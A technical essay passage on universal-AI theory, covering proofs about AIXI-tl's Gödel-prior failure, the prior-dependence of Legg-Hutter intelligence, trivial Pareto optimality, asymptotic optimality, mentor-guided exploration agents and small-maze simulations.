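The argument about AIXI-tl in *How to make AIXI-tl incapable of learning* is informal, but Leike proved that a different problem can disable AIXI-tl completely. The proof uses what Leike calls the Gödel prior, and it assumes that the validity proofs AIXI-tl requires are in Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers.

Let q be a program that lists the consequences of these axioms and halts if it finds a contradiction. Leike defines a universal machine that runs q for k steps in cycle k. If q halts, the machine outputs a value estimate of 2, which is too high because no value exceeds 1. Otherwise it runs the agent's program as usual.

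If Peano arithmetic is consistent, then q never halts and the new machine behaves like the old one. But a proof that a given program never overestimates would prove that q never halts, and so that Peano arithmetic is consistent. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, Peano arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency if it is consistent. No program can therefore pass the test, not even one that always estimates 0, so AIXI-tl has no program to follow, whatever its limits on program length, running time and proof length.

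Leike adds that the dogmatic and indifference priors can cause the same problems for AIXI-tl as for AIXI. The table compares the hash game with the dogmatic prior and includes the Gödel prior, under which AIXI-tl has been proved to fail.

| | AIXI-tl in the hash game | AIXI with a dogmatic prior | AIXI-tl with the Gödel prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent lacks | A proof that the current string is a hash | Experience of actions outside π | A program that it can prove valid |
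| Status of the result | Informal argument | Theorem, while π is worth more than ε | Theorem, if Peano arithmetic is consistent |
| Does more computing power help? | Yes, at about 2^256 hash computations per round | No, AIXI already has unlimited computation | No |
| Does forced exploration help? | No, the agent has already tried both buttons | Yes, but no fixed amount is enough for every prior | No |
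| Part played by the programming language | It must favour models that reverse the payment rule | It must favour environments that punish departures from π | It must include a check whose outcome the axioms cannot settle |

Suppose an operator in the altered hash game makes each agent press button 1 once, and each receives the reward of 1. For AIXI with the dogmatic prior described above, that reward rules out ν, and AIXI goes back to acting on ξ. But the reward gives AIXI-tl information only about the round that has just ended, so it faces the same problem with the next string.

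## Which optimality claims survive, in proofs and in simulations

Hutter's theorem about AIXI-tl compares provable value estimates, not rewards. It therefore remains true in the hash game even if the agent never wins a dollar, and even though the program "always press 1" easily fits within any reasonable l and t.

Suppose "always press 1" estimates its value as 0 in every round, so AIXI-tl accepts it. The theorem then requires only that AIXI-tl's own estimate be at least 0, and does not limit how often the agent presses button 0. If the program always estimated 1, it would overestimate its value after some histories, such as a thousand presses of button 1 without a reward, and AIXI-tl would reject it. A more careful program could wait for a long run of rewards before raising its estimate. It would still have to justify the higher estimate, and most of the value of button 1 comes from the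 hash model, which no program can confirm in time.

A theorem comparing the rewards earned in every environment would be more useful, but no agent could satisfy it. For any agent, some computable environment punishes the button it presses first, and a very short, fast program that always presses the other button gets the maximum reward there. Hutter therefore had to compare something else. But his theorem can be true and still guarantee almost nothing. Under Leike's Gödel prior, for example, no program passes the validity test, so the theorem holds because there are no programs to compare AIXI-tl with.

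### Legg-Hutter intelligence

The claim that AIXI is the most intelligent agent rests on a measure proposed by Shane Legg and Hutter. A policy's Legg-Hutter intelligence is its value averaged over all computable environments, with a universal prior as the weights:

Υ(π) = Σ w(ν) · V(π, ν)

This score equals the value of π under the universal mixture ξ before any interaction, so AIXI scores highest. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that no other agent has a higher expected reward under the same prior, although AIXI does not get the highest reward in every environment.

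Leike and Hutter show that, for any version of the measure, an AIXI with a different prior can score arbitrarily close to the minimum. Their construction starts with a policy that minimises expected reward under the measure's prior. That policy isn't computable, but a computable policy can copy its first actions from a stored table. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, all rewards after step 459 together count for less than 1% of the total, so a table covering 459 steps gives a score within 0.01 of the minimum. A dogmatic prior with a small enough ε makes AIXI follow the table for those 459 steps, and its later actions change the score by less than another 0.01.

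One can also keep AIXI as it is and change the measure used to score it. The new measure could give a weight of 0.999 to an environment where the reward is 0 forever if the agent's first action is the one AIXI would take, and 1 forever otherwise. AIXI then scores at most 0.001, while any policy that takes a different first action scores at least 0.999.

Any computable policy, including one that does nothing, can score within ε of the maximum under a suitable prior. Leike and Hutter derive this from the dogmatic prior, but a simpler argument also covers uncomputable policies. For any given policy, a prior can put weight 0.999 on an environment that gives reward 1 forever if the agent's first action matches that policy's. The policy then scores at least 0.999, and no policy can reach 1. Every other policy with the same first action scores within 0.001 of it, so this version of the measure hardly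 distinguishes between them.

Bill Hibbard had argued in *Bias and No Free Lunch in Formal Measures of Intelligence* (2009) that the measure is biased unless one restricts the choice of universal machine. These results mean that "most intelligent" has no definite meaning until someone fixes the programming language, though none of them implies that an AIXI with an ordinary language would score badly. *From AGI to ASI* calls the universal prior "not an arbitrary choice". That is fair for the rule that simpler environments get more weight, but the rule does not determine which environments count as simple.

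### Every policy is Pareto optimal

Hutter proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal. Leike and Hutter proved that every other policy is too, which makes the property useless as a standard.

Suppose some policy π were not Pareto optimal. Then another policy σ would do at least as well as π in every computable environment and better in at least one. The two policies must therefore choose different actions after some history h that both can reach, at a time when later rewards still count. Define an environment μ that produces the observations and rewards in h, then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent takes π's next action and 0 forever if it takes any other. Both policies receive the same rewards during h, but π receives more afterwards, so σ does worse than π in μ, which contradicts the assumption.

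The environment μ is computable even if π is not, because the program for μ only has to contain one finite history and one action. The environment also needs only finitely many states, so the result holds for much smaller classes of environments.

By this argument, "always press 0" is a Pareto optimal policy for the hash game's two buttons, because some environment rewards exactly that choice. If the class contained only the hash game, "always press 1" would beat it. Pareto optimality is trivial here because, for every policy, the class includes an environment that rewards it, and the definition counts all environments equally. Weighting the environments would solve this but would bring back the problem of choosing a prior.

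### Learning to act well in the long run

Asymptotic optimality uses no weights because it requires success in every computable environment. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if the gap between its value and the best possible value shrinks to 0 with probability 1. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average gap over all steps so far shrinks to 0, which allows large mistakes as long as they become rare.

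AIXI is not even weakly asymptotically optimal. Leike and Hutter credit this result to Laurent Orseau, who published it in 2010 and extended it in 2013. They explain that a Bayesian agent that discounts future rewards has to start exploiting what it knows early, so it keeps the biases of its prior. But a Bayesian agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if it considers only environments in which it can always get from any state to any other, and if it looks further ahead as time passes.

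Lattimore and Hutter proved in 2011 that no deterministic agent can be strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments. Kim and Lee (2026) state in *A Model-Free Universal AI* that the proof also rules out getting within ε of the optimum for any ε below 1/4.

An example with two buttons shows why randomness helps. Suppose one button pays 1/2 per step and the other pays nothing but might later start paying 1. An agent that stops testing the second button will miss the change in some environment. If it tests at fixed times and its discount factor is 1/2, the next reward makes up half of its value, so each test leaves that value at least 1/4 below the optimum. If it instead tests with probability 1/t at step t, its expected loss is at most 1/(2t), which is 0.0005 at step 1,000, and it still tests infinitely often. On average, it makes about 7 tests in the first thousand steps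 and 14 in the first million.

This simple schedule is not enough in general because it can miss rare events, as *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) points out. If the second button reveals something only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, the agent will test it at those steps only once on average, even over an infinite future. The chance of missing all of them is about 29%. Agents with guarantees for all computable environments explore in more elaborate ways.

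| Agent | How it explores | Sense in which it is asymptotically optimal |
|---|---|---|
| BayesExp | In bursts, when the information it expects to gain exceeds a shrinking threshold | Weak: the average gap over time shrinks to 0 |
| Thompson sampling | It draws one environment at random from its current beliefs, acts for a while as if that one were true, and draws again | In mean: the expected gap shrinks to 0 |
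| Inq | At random, and more often when it expects to learn more | Strong: the gap shrinks to 0 with probability 1 |

The entry for Thompson sampling follows Catt's *On the Foundations of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2022). Cohen and colleagues describe the same agent as weakly asymptotically optimal.

Inq was the first agent proven to be strongly asymptotically optimal in this class. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019) give the proof in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, assuming that Inq does not become more and more far-sighted over time. Inq considers "expeditions" of every length, each planned to change its beliefs as much as possible. Its prior leaves only a finite amount to learn, so the expected gain from exploring and the probability of exploring both go to 0. By then, Inq can predict the results of any course of action, including those it doesn't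 take.

The guarantee doesn't cover speed. At each step, Inq decides at random whether to continue an expedition. For an expedition of m steps, the probability of taking any one step is at most 1/(m²(m+1)), which is 1/1,100 when m is ten. The chance of choosing all ten steps in a row this way is less than one in 10^30.

Kim and Lee prove that an agent called AIQI ends up within a chosen ε of the optimum if it explores at random at a low enough fixed rate. AIQI has no model of its environment and predicts the rewards that would follow each action. For ε = 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.9, an exploration rate of one step in 1,000 is low enough for the proof. The proof also requires AIQI's hypotheses to include the correct prediction of its own future rewards, which depend on its behaviour. The known way to ensure this uses a reflective oracle, an idealised device that answers questions about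 programs that can themselves consult it.

### The cost of trying everything

Armstrong's Heaven and Hell environments show that a strongly asymptotically optimal agent can lose all future reward. An agent that always output 0 would be far from optimal in Heaven, so a strongly asymptotically optimal agent must eventually output 1 there. Heaven and Hell look the same until the agent outputs 1, so it must also output 1 in Hell, where it receives no reward from then on. It still counts as asymptotically optimal, because no policy could do better from that point.

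Cohen and colleagues prove a much more general result. They assume that the true environment never offers nearly maximal rewards forever, since an agent receiving them could safely stop exploring. Then, for any event, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will with probability 1 either see the event happen or permanently lose any recognisable opportunity to bring it about. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or unable to destroy itself. They call the second outcome incapacitation, because a capable agent in the real world normally has the means to destroy itself. Catt, whose thesis includes this work, sums up the result as "essentially it will die", although the theorem also allows for incapacitation.

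Their alternative, an agent called Mentee, leaves exploration to a mentor. It hands over control more often when it expects to learn more from doing so. In the limit, it performs at least as well as the mentor and almost never asks for help. This aim is more modest than asymptotic optimality, and the agent's safety depends on the mentor.

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) takes this idea further by deliberately making the agent fear hell. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior also allows rewards as low as −L, where L is large. Once the agent is getting good rewards, its prior implies that trying something new could gain it little and lose it a lot. A mentor takes over whenever the agent's expected value falls to −1 or below. Mentors also take over at random for short periods. The probability that such a period begins is 10% at step 1,000 and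 1% at step 1,000,000.

The agent learns to do about as well as its best mentor at all but a vanishing share of steps. If L is large enough, it also never triggers a given simple kind of event before a mentor does. However, harmless new actions look as dangerous to the agent as harmful ones, so it may be unable to achieve things its mentors cannot. A dogmatic prior also keeps an agent to familiar actions by making others look dangerous, but then there is no mentor to try anything else.

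### Simulations in small mazes

*AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016) compares several of these agents in a browser-based simulation. The standard test is a 10 × 10 maze with one dispenser, a square that gives a reward with probability 0.75. The AIXI-like agent has one hypothesis for each square where the dispenser might be, at most 100, and it plans by sampling possible futures.

This agent found the reward much sooner than Thompson sampling, which did not reach the dispenser before step 50 in any of 50 runs. Aslanides attributes this to Thompson sampling's tendency to commit to poor plans. Thompson sampling still did better than Q-learning (a standard method that learns the value of actions directly) with random exploration. An asymptotic guarantee therefore doesn't imply good early performance, and AIXI's approach can do well when it has only a few hypotheses and one of them is true.

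The choice of prior also affected how much the agent earned. In another version, the AIXI-like agent treated every square separately and gave each a high probability of containing a dispenser. Finding the real one didn't lower its estimates for the other squares, so it explored too much and earned less. This is the opposite of the problem with a dogmatic prior, which causes too little exploration.

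A further experiment supports the way BayesExp and Inq measure information. Agents that looked for unpredictable observations got stuck on a source of random noise, but an agent that looked for the largest expected change in its beliefs explored normally.

Catt reports that Inq outperformed other asymptotically optimal agents in 10 × 10 and 20 × 20 mazes. In a 10 × 10 maze with traps, averaged over 20 runs, Mentee did better than the asymptotically optimal agents, which often fell into the traps. It also did better than its deliberately weak mentor.

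These experiments cannot show how AIXI would behave with a universal prior, because their hypothesis classes are tiny by comparison. Limited planning can also affect the results. With a very small planning budget, even an agent that knew the true maze never found the dispenser. The simulations don't test AIXI-tl either, because their agents sample futures and don't have to prove that their estimates are valid.

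### The search for a natural prior

AIXI's claim to the highest intelligence would be more convincing if there were a natural universal machine. Leike and Hutter describe Markus Müller's 2010 attempt to find one. His method was to move at random from machine to machine, favouring those that the current machine can simulate with a short interpreter. If the share of time spent at each machine approached a fixed value, those shares would rank the machines without depending on a reference language. Müller found that no stable distribution exists.

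Averaging over all universal machines doesn't remove the choice either. Young (2026), in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, proves that such averages produce exactly the same set of priors as single machines do, because someone still has to choose the weights and could put 99.9% on one bad machine. Young concludes that any class of better machines would have to restrict these weights.

Young's predictor can at least correct its weights by training on a set of sequences. If the machine that generated the data starts with a weight of 1/1,024, the predictor loses less than 10 bits relative to that machine, no matter how large the dataset is. This result is about prediction, and similar training would help an agent with a dogmatic prior only if the data showed what happens when an agent departs from the dogma.

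Another option is to trust only conclusions that hold for every universal machine, which is the approach *Realism about the external world* (2026) takes to prediction. By that standard, AIXI can still learn the value of its own policy and Orseau's negative result still holds, but the claim that AIXI ranks highest in intelligence fails.

One can accept all this and still defend AIXI as a model of how an agent should act on the beliefs it has. Leike and Hutter themselves say that Bayesian agents balance exploration and exploitation in the Bayes-optimal way. This defence is sound, but it does not cover the beliefs an agent starts with. Ebtekar and Cohen note that whether AIXI avoids traps or is steered into them depends on its prior.

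Recent extensions of AIXI also define success relative to an agent's beliefs. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that predict their own actions as well as their surroundings, which lets them reason about other agents like themselves. If an agent's hypotheses include the true universe, its predictions converge to the truth. The agents' behaviour converges to what the paper calls a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent's policy is close to the best response to its own beliefs.
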